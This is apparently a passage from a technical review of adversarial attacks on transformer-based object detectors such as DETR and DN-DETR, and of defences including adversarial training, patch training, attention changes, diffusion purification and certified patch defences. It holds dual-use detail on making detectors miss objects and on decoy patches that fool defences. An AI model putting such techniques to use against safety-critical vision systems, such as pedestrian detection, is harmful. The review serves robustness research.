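Nguyen and colleagues' transferred attacks on DETR hurt small objects most and affected medium and large ones about equally. With two substitute models, the losses were 17.6 per cent on medium objects and 17.5 per cent on large ones. If extra tokens strongly protected objects, large ones should have lost clearly less. Grounding DINO with Swin-B did show that pattern, losing 5.5 per cent on medium objects and 1.5 per cent on large ones. Liang and colleagues likewise found that large objects remained difficult for their query-based attack on convolutional detectors.

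In relative terms, small objects are usually easier to hide when the attack leaves some detections intact. These studies don't isolate the effect of the number of tokens, because large objects are also easier to detect without an attack. Neither Yahn and colleagues nor Jayasundara and colleagues report scores by object size, so it is unclear whether AFOG or the attention attack follows the same pattern.

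### Where AFOG fails

AFOG's most common failure after ten iterations is that the detector still finds the image's central subject, such as a person. Yahn and colleagues examine two of these failures on DETR-R50. In one, the pixel weighting map heavily weights a distant person on the left, and the detector reports many nonexistent objects there but still finds the main subject. In the other, the map seems to miss a fire hydrant, which the detector still finds.

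Yahn and colleagues conclude that the map had learned to focus on the wrong pixels. This may partly explain the failure, but the map only scales a perturbation that covers nearly the whole image, so the hydrant was almost certainly perturbed too. A weak gradient on the hydrant could also have caused both the unfocused map and the failure. Rerunning the attack on the same images without the map, or with more iterations, would help test these explanations.

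Their other pictures show various errors. On one image, EVA keeps the box around a couch but labels it a bed, while ViTDet keeps the label "couch" but misplaces the box. Both versions of DETR falsely detect a large couch in one image and several small cats in another. AFOG also has trouble suppressing detections of people in two of the five images shown for ViTDet, EVA and DETA, and it leaves several detections intact in two of the five shown for Swin-L.

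The central subject might be harder to hide because it often fills much of the frame. It is also usually in focus and unobstructed, and the detector may be more confident about it from the start, which could also explain these failures. Yahn and colleagues don't report failure rates by size, position or confidence, which could help separate these factors.

### Attention maps before and after an attack

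An attention map takes one token, usually on an object, and shades the image according to how much attention that token pays to each region. Three groups have published such maps for DETR's last encoder layer:

- **Yahn and colleagues** select a point on an elephant. At the start of the attack, its attention covers the elephant's shape, and by the eighth iteration that structure has disappeared. In the two cases where AFOG failed, the attention still follows the objects.
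- **Nazeri and colleagues** show one COCO image. The highlighted region covers the whole object at first and shrinks under PGD and C&W. It is faintest under their own decoder-loss attack.
- **Jayasundara and colleagues** show attention flattening across the image within a few iterations of their attack. AFOG leaves some of the structure in their examples, along with several detections.

Detection fails in all three sets of pictures, but attention changes in different ways. Shrinking suggests attention has become more concentrated or weaker around the object, while flattening means it has spread out. Some of the difference may come from how the maps are displayed. If the software rescales the colours for each map, tiny variations in nearly uniform attention can look like structure.

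Nazeri and colleagues take the faint map as a sign that their attack affects the model's predictions most. Their scores don't consistently support this. PGD with the larger step did more damage to DETR-R50 on COCO and to all four models on KITTI, so a fainter attention map doesn't reliably indicate a stronger attack.

#### What the averages hide

Jayasundara and colleagues average DETR's attention over its eight heads, which can hide important differences between heads. With four heads and four regions, for example, each head could give 97 per cent of its attention to a different region and 1 per cent to each of the others. The average would be 25 per cent everywhere, the same as if every head had spread its attention evenly. The researchers' attack pushes each head towards its target separately, so their flat maps probably do come from heads with evenly spread attention. AFOG has no such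 objective, so averaging could hide heads that still attend to the object.

A single map also shows very little of the model. For the earlier example photograph with 1,000 tokens, DETR's encoder has 48,000 rows of attention weights across its six layers and eight heads. A map that averages the heads for one token in one layer uses eight of those rows. It leaves out the values, so it can show a lot of attention on a region that contributes little to the output. Jayasundara and colleagues' pictures for DINO differ from these maps because they show sampling points coloured by weight.

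#### Correlation without intervention

Yahn and colleagues' pictures are the most informative of these because they compare successful and failed attacks, and show that the attention stays intact where the detections survive. But this would happen whether the damage starts in the attention or in the backbone's features. Only an intervention, such as restoring the clean attention weights, could separate the two explanations.

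Measuring attention over many images would at least show whether the pattern holds beyond a few selected ones. For each object, a researcher could measure what share of its tokens' attention falls inside its own box before and after the attack. If attention loss is closely linked to failure, this share should drop much more for objects the detector no longer finds than for objects it still detects in the same image. Comparing objects of similar size and initial confidence would make the test more convincing.

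### "Catastrophic forgetting"

Yahn and colleagues describe the loss of attention structure as "catastrophic forgetting". This term normally means that a network loses an old skill when training on a new task overwrites the weights that skill depended on, but AFOG keeps the model's weights frozen.

When DETR is given the clean elephant picture again after the attack, it computes the same attention as before and finds the elephant. The attack changed only the activations for the perturbed image, so the model has not forgotten anything. Forgetting would affect every later image, and fixing it would require retraining or restoring the old weights. The damage from the attack ends with the perturbed input, except in video models such as SAM 3 that carry information from one frame to the next, and even their weights stay the same.

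## Tests of defences that retrain or redesign the detector

Training on attacked images makes detection transformers more robust, but the tests of this mostly use attacks on the detector's output. Jayasundara and colleagues leave it to future work to design defences that make encoder attention robust. Alam and colleagues planned to try adversarial training and constraints on deformable attention after developing their patch attacks.

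Yahn and colleagues attacked DINO partly because of its existing denoising training, which might have offered some protection. In this training, the model learns to recover correct boxes and labels from noisy ones. AFOG still removed most of DINO's accuracy, probably because the training adds noise to the boxes and labels that the decoder receives, not to the pixels. Nazeri and colleagues conclude that attention itself gives detectors no additional protection.

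### Adversarial training

Adversarial training searches for harmful perturbations during training and teaches the detector to find the objects anyway. For a detector with weights $\theta$, the problem is

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\Big(L_{\text{cls}}(x+\delta)+L_{\text{box}}(x+\delta)\Big)\right]$$

The inner maximisation searches for the perturbation $\delta$ that most increases the label and box errors. The outer minimisation then adjusts the weights to reduce the average of these errors over the training images.

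The inner search slows training about tenfold when it takes ten PGD steps per weight update. Li and colleagues avoid most of this extra computation with a method called FreeAT. A single backward pass through the network can provide the gradients for both the weights and the pixels, so FreeAT updates both at once. It uses each batch of images four times in a row, carrying the perturbation over each time. It also goes through the dataset a quarter as many times, which keeps the total training time similar to that of ordinary training.

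FreeAT worked about as well as the full ten-step search on Faster R-CNN. On the PASCAL VOC dataset, with a budget of 8/255, FreeAT scored 69.7 on clean images and 32.2 under attack, while the ten-step search scored 68.9 and 32.4. These scores use a single overlap threshold of 0.5.

#### Retesting older defences

Li and colleagues also retested three earlier defences. The original studies had used PGD with a step as large as the whole budget. Li and colleagues used 20 steps, each a quarter of the budget, the most effective of the four step sizes they tried.

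One defence, AARD, trains a separate network to distinguish attacked images from clean ones. Its developers reported a score of 41.5 under an attack on the label loss. When the attack used the smaller steps and the same budget, the score fell to 0.7, below the 1.3 of an undefended detector. The separate network recognised large changes but could miss changes made in several small updates.

The other two defences, MTD and CWAT, still gave protection when retested, but no more than plain adversarial training. During training, MTD attacks whichever of the label and box errors is larger for each object, while CWAT gives different weights to common and rare classes. Under the label attack, Faster R-CNN scored 18.2 with MTD, 19.1 with CWAT and 19.0 with plain adversarial training.

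The most effective step size for an attack depends on the model. Nazeri and colleagues found that a larger step did more damage to undefended DETR models, but it was the smaller step that broke AARD. Researchers should therefore test a defence against several step sizes before calling it robust.

### Adversarially trained backbones

Developers usually train a detector's backbone on the ImageNet classification dataset first, then train the whole detector on a smaller detection dataset. Earlier defences used attacked images only in the second stage. Li and colleagues instead start with a backbone already adversarially trained on ImageNet. They then train the whole detector with FreeAT, setting the backbone's learning rate to a tenth of the usual value so that the backbone keeps its robustness.

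One of their detectors is DN-DETR, which uses dense attention in its encoder, as DETR does. The table gives its average precision on COCO under 20-step attacks with a budget of 4/255. The combined attack raises both label and box errors and accounts for how often each class appears in the image.

| Training | Backbone | Clean | Label attack | Box attack | Combined attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
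| Ordinary | ResNet-50 | 41.4 | 0.1 | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Adversarial, second stage only | ResNet-50 | 28.4 | 11.0 | 23.5 | 10.0 |
| Adversarial, both stages | ResNet-50 | 31.8 | 16.8 | 25.0 | 15.9 |
| Adversarial, both stages | ConvNeXt-T | 34.2 | 19.9 | 27.9 | 18.7 |

The robust ResNet-50 backbone improves both clean accuracy and robustness compared with adversarial training in the second stage alone. But the detector still scores 9.6 points lower on clean images than the ordinary model, which is a large loss for an application that is rarely attacked. The combined attack then halves that lower score.

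Adversarially training the backbone on ImageNet also usually takes three or four times as long as ordinary training, though developers can download backbones already trained this way. Longer training in the second stage doesn't replace a robust backbone. In tests on PASCAL VOC, extending that stage tenfold gave only a slight improvement with an ordinary backbone.

Li and colleagues conclude that the backbone matters more for robustness than the rest of the detector. With robust ResNet-50 backbones, DN-DETR scored 16.8 under the label attack, while the convolutional detectors Faster R-CNN and FCOS scored 14.8 and 15.5. Switching to ConvNeXt-T raised all three scores by 3 to 5 points.

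A smaller experiment by Li and colleagues helps to explain why. They split a ResNet-50 image classifier into two halves and applied adversarial training to only one half at a time. Under attack, the classifier was 38.6 per cent accurate when they trained the early half and 9.9 per cent accurate when they trained the later half. Small errors grow as they pass through a network, so they are easier to stop early.

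A backbone that suppresses a whole-image perturbation also gives the attacker less control over the encoder's queries and keys, whatever the attack's objective.

#### Fewer or more attention layers

Li and colleagues also moved computation from DN-DETR's encoder to its backbone by cutting the encoder from six layers to three and adding three blocks to the ConvNeXt-T backbone. The clean score rose from 34.2 to 34.7, and the score under the label attack rose from 19.9 to 20.3. The gains are small and may come from the deeper backbone, but the detector didn't become less robust overall with half of the encoder's attention layers removed.

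Alam and colleagues found the opposite pattern with patch attacks on deformable attention, which became less effective as they added layers to the model. Both results may hold, because a patch that redirects sampling points works through the attention layers, while an attack on the detection loss can disrupt the backbone. Choosing the number of layers based on one kind of attack would be risky.

### Whether adversarial training covers attention attacks

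In principle, the minimax problem already includes attacks on attention. The inner maximum is taken over every perturbation within the budget, and a perturbation that removes detections by corrupting attention also raises the detection loss, so a perfect search would find it.

In practice, the search follows the gradient of the detection loss, which in ordinary models captures little of the effect of changing attention weights. FreeAT's search is also crude because each step is as large as the whole budget. With a budget of 4/255, every pixel value changes by −4, 0 or +4 levels. During training, the detector may therefore see few images that make its attention fail badly.

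AFOG did less damage to an undefended DETR than the attention attack did with the same budget, so adversarial training that relies on the detection loss can miss much worse perturbations.

Li and colleagues tested their detectors only with attacks on label and box losses. They had full access to the model, so these were adaptive attacks in the usual sense, but none targeted the encoder's logits. They have released their code and trained detectors, so it should be fairly easy to fill this gap by running the four attention targets against DN-DETR with a budget of 4/255 and 20 steps. A score well below 15.9, the result for the combined attack, would mean the published tests overstate DN-DETR's robustness, while a score of 15.9 or above would suggest that ordinary adversarial training already covers this kind of attack.

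If the defence failed, the obvious remedy would be to include attention attacks in training. This would take more compute, because FreeAT is efficient only when the weights and the pixels use the same loss. An attention objective for the pixels would need its own backward pass through the encoder and backbone.

Robust training also doesn't prevent attacks from transferring between detectors. Attacks computed on other adversarially trained detectors lowered DN-DETR's score at the 0.5 overlap threshold from 49.1 to between 33.9 and 35.9, compared with 27.7 for a direct attack. The most effective transferred attacks came from detectors with the same backbone as DN-DETR. Attackers could therefore use a public robust backbone as a good starting point for a substitute model.

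### Training against visible patches

A detector that resists faint changes across the whole image may still fail when an attacker changes a small area completely. *PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from the same research group, trains detectors on both kinds of change at once.

During training, PBCAT gives each object a 50 per cent chance of receiving a patch at a random position near the centre of its box. It divides the patch into 64 squares and keeps the half with the largest gradients, where changes should do the most harm. It then adds a perturbation of up to 4/255 to the whole image. In the version for DN-DETR, the side of the patch is a fifth of the box's diagonal. For a pedestrian in a box 160 pixels wide and 320 high, the squares it keeps cover 5 per cent of the box.

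The next table shows DN-DETR's average precision at an overlap threshold of 0.5. PGDPatch puts a small patch on every object in COCO images, and AdvPatch puts one on people. AdvTexture and AdvCaT cover the clothes of computer-generated people with adversarial patterns.

| Training | PGDPatch | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.3 | 2.4 | 0.3 | 2.8 |
| Whole-image attacks | 32.0 | 23.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
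| PBCAT | 32.7 | 56.3 | 16.8 | 56.8 |

Training DN-DETR on whole-image attacks protects it considerably against small patches, but not against the clothing. PBCAT helps greatly against AdvPatch and AdvCaT, but is barely better than whole-image training against PGDPatch.

The results also vary between detectors. With whole-image training, Faster R-CNN scored 30.5 and 39.6 against the two clothing attacks that defeated DN-DETR. With PBCAT, it scored 60.2 against AdvTexture, compared with 16.8 for DN-DETR. Whole-image training lowered FCOS's score under AdvPatch from 53.9 to 29.9. A defence that works on a convolutional detector therefore needs a separate test on a transformer.

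Training on both patches and a faint whole-image perturbation seems to be essential. When Li and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN on patches alone, it scored 35.4 under AdvPatch, slightly below the undefended model's 37.3. Adding the perturbation raised the score to 72.8, and selecting squares by gradient raised it to 77.6. The full method lowered the score on clean photographs of people only from 96.2 to 95.4, though detecting people in these photographs is much easier than detecting the 80 categories in COCO.

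None of the four attacks in the table uses an attention objective. All four change the objects themselves, whereas Attention-Fool puts its patch near a corner of the image. PBCAT's training patches always lie on objects, and for DN-DETR they change pixel values by at most 32 levels out of 255, while Attention-Fool can set pixels to any value. If a corner patch still removed most detections from a PBCAT-trained DN-DETR, the model would have learned to recognise partly covered objects without learning to ignore a distant patch.

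#### Matching the clean model's features

Yerushalmi Levi, Grolman and colleagues (2025), in *KDAT*, come closer to defending the encoder. They make two copies of a trained detector. One copy, the teacher, keeps its weights fixed and processes clean images. The other, the student, processes the same images with adversarial patches and learns to reproduce the teacher's features. For DETR, the main part of the loss is

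$$\alpha_1L_{\text{det}}+\alpha_2\|E_S-E_T\|_p+\alpha_3\|C_S-C_T\|_p+\alpha_4\|D_S-D_T\|_p$$

where $E$, $C$ and $D$ are the encoder outputs, label probabilities and decoder outputs of the student $S$ and teacher $T$. The weights $\alpha$ balance the four terms. Similar terms for clean images help the student keep its ordinary accuracy. For the encoder term, the teacher sees a black square in place of the patch, because the student can't be expected to reconstruct what the patch hides.

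The encoder term penalises any change in the encoder's output, whether it comes from misdirected attention weights or from the values.

The method needed only 200 COCO images and doesn't slow the detector down in use. The table shows DETR's mAP on clean and patched images.

| Patch attack | Undefended | Adversarial training | KDAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPatch | 58.9 → 35.2 | 57.9 → 47.0 | 61.3 → 50.1 |
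| Google's patch | 54.8 → 31.0 | 57.2 → 41.0 | 57.9 → 43.5 |
| Masked PGD | 53.4 → 32.7 | 52.3 → 40.3 | 55.9 → 43.5 |

KDAT improves both scores in every row, so robustness doesn't always reduce clean accuracy. On patched images, it scores about 3 points higher than plain adversarial training.

However, these attacks were fairly weak, leaving the undefended DETR with more than half of its score. Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues also chose attacked images that had succeeded against the undefended model, which is a much easier test for the defence than an attack designed for the defended model. When they adapted the attack to the defence, it needed only 8 to 10 per cent more iterations to mislead the detector, a small obstacle for an attacker with access to the model.

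KDAT's listed contributions include robustness to attacks on transformer-based detectors, but none of the three attacks in the table targets a detector's attention. A stronger test would compute Attention-Fool patches directly on the trained student. If these patches moved the student encoder's output far from the teacher's and removed most detections, the student would have learned to handle particular patches without its encoder becoming stable.

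### Changing the attention mechanism

Researchers have also proposed changing the attention mechanism, mostly in models other than detectors. The analysis of dense attention suggests how each change could help a detection transformer and where it might fail.

#### Softening the softmax

The simplest change divides the attention logits by a temperature $T$ greater than 1:

$$a_{ij}=\frac{e^{b_{ij}/T}}{\sum_k e^{b_{ik}/T}}$$

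An attacker then needs a lead $T$ times as large to capture the same share of a query's attention. With 1,000 tokens, capturing 99 per cent of the attention requires a lead of about 11.5 when $T=1$ and about 23 when $T=2$.

Softening made image classifiers more robust to patches with little loss of clean accuracy, but a detector could lose more because its attention rows are longer. If one key's logit is 10 higher than all the others, setting $T=2$ lowers that key's share of the attention from 99 to 43 per cent in a classifier with 196 tokens, and from 96 to 13 per cent in a detector with 1,000 tokens.

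Softening spreads attention more evenly, so it could help the dispersion attack. If dispersion succeeded with a smaller budget than it needed before softening, that would count against this defence. Retraining the model with a higher temperature may also fail, because the model can learn larger query and key matrices that cancel the change.

#### Penalising large singular values

SpecFormer, a 2024 design for image classifiers, adds a penalty on the largest singular values of the attention matrices. A simple version of such a training loss is

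$$L+\lambda_Q\,\sigma_{\max}(W_Q)+\lambda_K\,\sigma_{\max}(W_K)+\lambda_V\,\sigma_{\max}(W_V)$$

where $L$ is the ordinary loss, $\sigma_{\max}$ the largest singular value and each $\lambda$ the strength of a penalty. Smaller query and key matrices limit how far a change in a token can move the logits, and a smaller value matrix limits the damage through the values. Unlike a fixed temperature, the penalty discourages the model from restoring large logits through these matrices.

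DETR would be a good model for testing a penalty on the largest singular value of the query-key product, because ordinary training greatly increases that value. But the detector also uses this product to concentrate on one object, so a strong penalty could reduce clean accuracy. Training might also offset the penalty by making the tokens larger, since the logits depend on token size as well as the matrices. If the singular values fell but Attention-Fool and dispersion still worked equally well, the singular values would be a poor target for a defence.

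Deformable attention has no query-key product to constrain, so the penalty would have to apply to the matrices that predict the sampling offsets and their weights.

#### Attention based on distance

Kim and colleagues, who proved that dot-product attention is not Lipschitz continuous, also proposed a version that is. It replaces the dot product with a negative squared distance and uses the same matrix $W$ for queries and keys:

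$$b_{ij}=-\frac{\|W^\top x_i-W^\top x_j\|^2}{\sqrt d}$$

In dot-product attention, a key can get high logits from many queries if it is large in a direction they share. For example, a key of 100 gets logits of 100, 200 and 300 from queries of 1, 2 and 3. If the logits are negative squared distances instead, the same key gets −9,801, −9,604 and −9,409, so the softmax gives it almost no weight compared with a key of 2.

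The shared matrix also puts each token at distance zero from itself, so its own logit is 0, the highest possible value. Other tokens can at most match that logit, so no single other token can take more than half of the query's attention in a head. One patch token could no longer capture 99 per cent of every query's attention, though four together could still take up to 80 per cent.

This guarantee applies to self-attention in the encoder, but not to cross-attention in the decoder, where queries and keys come from different sources. It also doesn't prevent dispersion, since an attacker could make tokens more alike until their distances were nearly equal. Kim and colleagues tested the mechanism on language modelling, so its effect on detection accuracy is an open question. If a patch could still make the detector miss distant objects while receiving less than half of each query's attention,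 preventing complete capture wouldn't be enough.

#### Encouraging different tokens to attend differently

*Robustifying Token Attention for Vision Transformers* (2023) addresses models that rely too heavily on a few tokens. One of its two techniques averages information from neighbouring tokens, so that no single token matters as much. The other penalises similar attention rows. Written directly for $N$ tokens, such a penalty is

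$$L_{\text{div}}=\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\frac{A_i\cdot A_j}{\|A_i\|\,\|A_j\|}$$

where $A_i$ is the row of attention weights for token $i$. If one patch captures every query, all the rows are the same and the penalty reaches its maximum of 1. The same happens if every query spreads its attention evenly, so the penalty discourages the results of both Attention-Fool and dispersion.

Penalising similarity between attention rows doesn't rule out other kinds of corruption. Permuting the logits makes DETR's detections collapse, yet it can leave the rows as different from one another as before. The penalty also applies only to training images, so unless these include attacked images, it gives no assurance about the attention on a perturbed photograph. The published tests cover image classification and segmentation, mainly with ordinary disturbances such as noise and blur. If a permutation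 or re-ranking attack succeeded where a dispersion attack had failed, it would show that the penalty leaves the detector open to other attacks on attention.

#### Filtering tokens by their attention

*Filtered-ViT* (2025) builds a vector median filter into a vision transformer and uses attention to help control it. This filter replaces a vector with the member of its neighbourhood that has the smallest total distance to the others, which removes isolated outliers. The design addresses a weakness in earlier patch defences for classifiers, several of which lost significant accuracy when the number of patches rose from one to four. Alam and colleagues' collaborative attack on detectors also uses more than one patch.

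Other defences suppress tokens that receive unusually high attention. This should work against a basic version of Attention-Fool, whose patch must attract attention to work. Marchiori Pietrosanti, Rossolini and Buttazzo (2026) attack such defences in vision transformers by adding a second patch as a decoy. The original patch causes the wrong prediction, while the decoy redirects attention to tokens the attacker has chosen, so the defence targets those tokens. The attacker can optimise the two patches separately, which is simpler than making one patch do both.

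If a decoy directed such a defence towards a pedestrian, it might suppress the tokens needed to detect that person. A test should therefore measure how many objects the detector misses, as well as whether the defence finds the original patch.

#### Limiting the sampling points

For deformable attention, a developer could limit how far each sampling point may move from its reference point. This would stop a source patch from redirecting points across the image to a target patch. The limit might not be enough, because Alam and colleagues' outward attack, which does not direct points to a particular place, did more damage than their inward one. Even a short move can take a point off a small object, and a limit tight enough to prevent this could stop the points from covering the whole of a large one.

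## Tests of defences that clean or check the image

A developer can defend a detector without changing its weights by filtering every image, cutting out suspicious regions or running a separate check on the detector. These defences work with existing models, but an attacker who knows about one can optimise the attack to get past it. Most published tests on detectors don't try such attacks and use convolutional models, so high scores in them are weak evidence that a defence would protect a detection transformer.

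### Compression and smoothing

Simple filters rely on the perturbation being much fainter than the objects. *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (2017) tested several on image classifiers, including one that cuts each colour from 256 levels to 8. If each new level covers 32 old values, a red value of 120 shares a level with the values from 96 to 127, so most small changes to it disappear. But an attack within the usual limit of 8/255 can raise it to 128, which is in the next level, and the filter then turns a change of 8 into one of about 32.

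JPEG compression splits the image into blocks of 8×8 pixels, describes each block as a sum of coarse and fine wave patterns, and replaces the strength $F$ of each pattern with $\text{round}(F/Q)$. The step size $Q$ is usually larger for fine patterns, so faint ones round to zero. Total variation smoothing produces an image close to the original but with fewer small differences between neighbouring pixels.

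*All You Need is RAW* (Zhang, Dong and Heide, 2021) compared such filters on Faster R-CNN, using PASCAL VOC images. The paper's own defence estimates the camera sensor's raw measurements from the image and develops them into a new image. The table shows mAP under three attacks with a budget of 4/255, including DAG, which was designed for detection and segmentation.

| Filter | FGSM | PGD | DAG |
|---|---|---|---|
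| JPEG | 35.9 | 33.5 | 25.1 |
| Total variation | 39.7 | 44.4 | 33.2 |
| Learned denoiser (HGD) | 40.1 | 45.9 | 37.2 |
| Raw-image defence | 59.4 | 60.2 | 54.1 |

The comparison has no scores for clean images or for attacked images without a filter, so it ranks the filters but doesn't show how much accuracy each one restores.

*A Self-supervised Approach for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) tested a stronger attack, with a perturbation of up to 16/255. It lowered the mAP of RetinaNet, another convolutional detector, from 53.8 to 5.2. JPEG compression and total variation smoothing helped only slightly and reduced accuracy on clean images.

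### Purification with diffusion models

A diffusion model generates images by removing noise step by step. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) uses one to clean an attacked image, by first adding random noise and then letting the model remove it. In the standard form, the noisy image is

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,(x+\delta)+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;n$$

where $\delta$ is the perturbation, $n$ is random noise with variance 1, and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise increases. If pixel values run from −1 to 1, a change of 8/255 becomes 0.063. With $\bar\alpha_t=0.9$, it shrinks to 0.060, while the noise has a standard deviation of 0.32, about five times as large. The model then rebuilds a plausible photograph, ideally without the perturbation.

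The noise has to be strong enough to remove the perturbation without erasing the content of the picture. This is probably harder for a detector than for a classifier, because noise that leaves a nearby bus recognisable could wipe out a distant pedestrian a few pixels wide in the same photograph.

*Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested a diffusion model and simpler filters on a YOLOv8 model set up to detect only stop signs. The table gives mAP at an overlap threshold of 0.5. Auto-PGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, and RP2 is an attack designed for physical objects such as road signs.

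| Attack | No defence | Median blur | Fewer colour levels | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 70.5 | 94.6 | 70.2 | 99.5 |
| FGSM | 72.7 | 85.5 | 74.0 | 97.8 |
| Auto-PGD | 95.1 | 98.8 | 93.8 | 99.5 |
| RP2 | 89.0 | 89.5 | 89.0 | 93.7 |

Diffusion gives the best score in every row, but the attacks were weak. Random noise did far more damage than Auto-PGD, which is normally one of the strongest attacks. The experiment shows that diffusion can repair mildly damaged pictures of one kind of sign, but it didn't include an attack that reduced the detector's score to almost zero.

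Purification can also make a model less accurate when there is little to repair. Chen and colleagues applied it to a model that estimates the distance to the car ahead. For cars 60 to 80 metres away, random noise caused an average error of only 0.14 metres, but after purification the model underestimated the distance by 5.27 metres. A car would have to purify every image because its software can't identify in advance which ones an attacker has altered.

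The diffusion model took one to two seconds per image, and the simple filters took about 20 milliseconds. Newer purifiers for image classifiers are faster than that diffusion model. *Instant Adversarial Purification with Adversarial Consistency Distillation* (2024) reports 0.1 seconds per ImageNet photograph, and *NADD* (2026) reports one second, with 44.2 per cent accuracy under attack.

*ODPure* (2026) uses diffusion to remove the visual triggers that set off backdoored detectors. In an adaptive test on a YOLO model, the trigger lowered mAP on COCO from 53.4 to 4.5. Purification restored it to 44.6, but the attack still succeeded 62.3 per cent of the time. Another trigger, which makes objects disappear, succeeded 96.1 per cent of the time while mAP fell by less than a point. A defence can therefore restore nearly all of the mAP and still fail on the objects the attacker targets.

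### Finding and repairing patches

*DiffPAD Denoising Diffusion Based Adversarial Patch Decontamination* (2025) reports that diffusion purifiers designed for whole-image perturbations are less effective against patches. This is probably because noise strong enough to hide a change of 8 levels in pixel values leaves a high-contrast patch clearly visible. Most patch defences therefore try to locate the patch first.

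*Segment and Recover* (Gu and Jafarnejadsani, 2025) describes SAR, a defence that needs no training on patches. SAR recompresses the image as a JPEG and maps where this changes the picture most, which highlights fine, high-contrast texture. It averages this map with a second one that compares the texture of each small window with that of its neighbours. A general-purpose segmentation model, FastSAM, then divides the image into regions, and SAR treats a region as a patch if the combined map covers enough of it. Finally, an inpainting network fills the region with plausible content based on the rest of the image.

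They tested SAR on DETR, YOLOv11 and Faster R-CNN. The table shows scores without and with SAR, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Images | DETR | YOLOv11 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.66 → 0.70 | 0.57 → 0.74 | 0.61 → 0.65 |
| Printable patch that lowers object scores | 0.57 → 0.86 | 0.46 → 0.66 | 0.51 → 0.69 |
| DPatch, 75×75 | 0.39 → 0.68 | 0.51 → 0.71 | 0.53 → 0.62 |
| Patch over 40% of the object's box | 0.36 → 0.75 | 0.58 → 0.70 | 0.61 → 0.88 |

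Gu and Jafarnejadsani call this score "certified recall" and describe it as the share of objects with provable robustness. But a proof would cover every patch of a given size. These scores vary with the particular patch and are also given for detectors with no defence, so they must be measurements.

Some of the scores are also odd. DETR with SAR scores higher on some patched images than on clean ones, and undefended YOLOv11 and Faster R-CNN score the same with the largest patch as they do on clean images. Two rival defences, LGS and Jujutsu, have six identical scores in a row on DETR. SAR probably helps, but the table is a poor basis for estimating how much.

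SAR adds about 55 milliseconds per image, nearly all of it for inpainting. SAR failed against a translucent patch, which lets the scene show through. If a patch hides most of a pedestrian, even better inpainting software can't reliably restore the hidden part, because the image doesn't show what was there.

#### Nine defences on the same detectors

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest comparison, covering 11 detectors and 13 attacks that place patches on objects. One detector, "DDETR", is presumably Deformable DETR, although the paper cites the original DETR for it. It was the most vulnerable of the 11, with an average precision for people of only 4.6 when undefended. The table shows how eight of the nine empirical defences changed that score, averaged over the patches and for the most damaging patch.

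| Defence | What it looks for | Average | Worst patch | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAD | Regions that don't fit their surroundings | 66.9 | 53.7 | 32.1 |
| NutNet | Regions unlike ordinary image data | 66.6 | 55.8 | 0.07 |
| LGS | Sharp changes between pixels | 58.5 | 29.6 | 0.83 |
| NAPGuard | Patches, using a trained detector | 57.8 | 46.9 | 0.46 |
| SAC | Patches, using trained segmentation | 46.3 | 20.6 | 0.04 |
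| Jedi | Areas of high entropy | 37.8 | 19.0 | 3.4 |
| DIFFender | Regions a diffusion model finds unusual | 36.8 | 12.0 | 12.2 |
| Zmask | Unusually strong internal features | 30.7 | 6.4 | 0.42 |

NutNet protected the detectors better than NAPGuard, even though NAPGuard drew the most accurate masks of the patches. PAD did well on digital images, but when Zheng and colleagues photographed printed patches, it often mistook people for patches and removed them, which hid them from the detector as the attacker intended.

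Patches that look like natural images were the hardest to find, but they did less damage when there was no defence. They left an average precision of 71 to 73, compared with 34 to 44 for more conspicuous patches. How well a trained defence works depends heavily on its training examples. SAC scored only 4.2 against AdvCloak, a patch it had not been trained on, but 71.3 after retraining on a wider collection that still excluded AdvCloak.

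None of these tests used a patch optimised to capture attention. Removing the patch should work well against Attention-Fool if the defence can find it, because replacing a single captured token with its clean version restored nearly all of DETR's detections. But the usual Attention-Fool patch is near a corner, away from the objects, and an attacker could make it smoother to avoid filters that search for sharp texture.

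### What a patch certificate guarantees

A certified defence comes with a proof that covers any patches of a stated size and number, whatever their pixels. ObjectSeeker does this by cutting the image along many vertical and horizontal lines, blanking out one side of each line and running the detector on all the resulting images.

Suppose a 64×64 patch lies between 48 and 112 pixels from the left edge of the earlier example photograph, and a pedestrian stands 600 pixels from the patch. Blanking the leftmost 200 pixels of the image removes the whole patch and leaves the pedestrian untouched. If the detector finds the pedestrian in this version, nothing the attacker paints on the patch can change that result.

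To certify an object $o$ in an image $x$, the defender has to check that

$$\text{for every patch position }\ell\text{, some mask }m\text{ hides }\ell\text{ and }f(m\odot x)\text{ detects }o$$

where $f$ is the detector and $m\odot x$ the masked image. The step that merges the results must also keep the detection. Certified recall is the share of real objects that pass this check. It is hardest to pass when the patch can lie on the object, because every mask that removes the patch then removes part of the object too.

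DetectorGuard offers a weaker guarantee, because an attacker can still hide a certified object, but doing so sets off an alert. It compares the detector's boxes with the output of a separate network in which each value depends on only a small part of the image, so a small patch can corrupt only a few values. DetectorGuard raises the alert if that network finds an object where the detector reports none. In the original evaluation, it certified objects against one 32×32-pixel patch in 416×416-pixel images, about 0.6 per cent of the area. DETR's encoder could not serve as the separate network, because dense attention lets one patch affect every token.

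Both guarantees cover only attacks that hide objects, so a patch may still cause false detections. They also don't hold if the patch is larger than the stated size. Neither covers perturbations of the whole image, because every masked version would still contain altered pixels.

Zheng and colleagues tested DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker on Faster R-CNN with one patch per scene. Against T-SEA, a known attack, DetectorGuard scored 70.6 and ObjectSeeker 71.5, compared with 43.7 for no defence and 86.1 for NutNet. These scores do not measure certified recall, so they leave out the main advantage of certification. NutNet may do much worse against an attack that nobody has tried yet.

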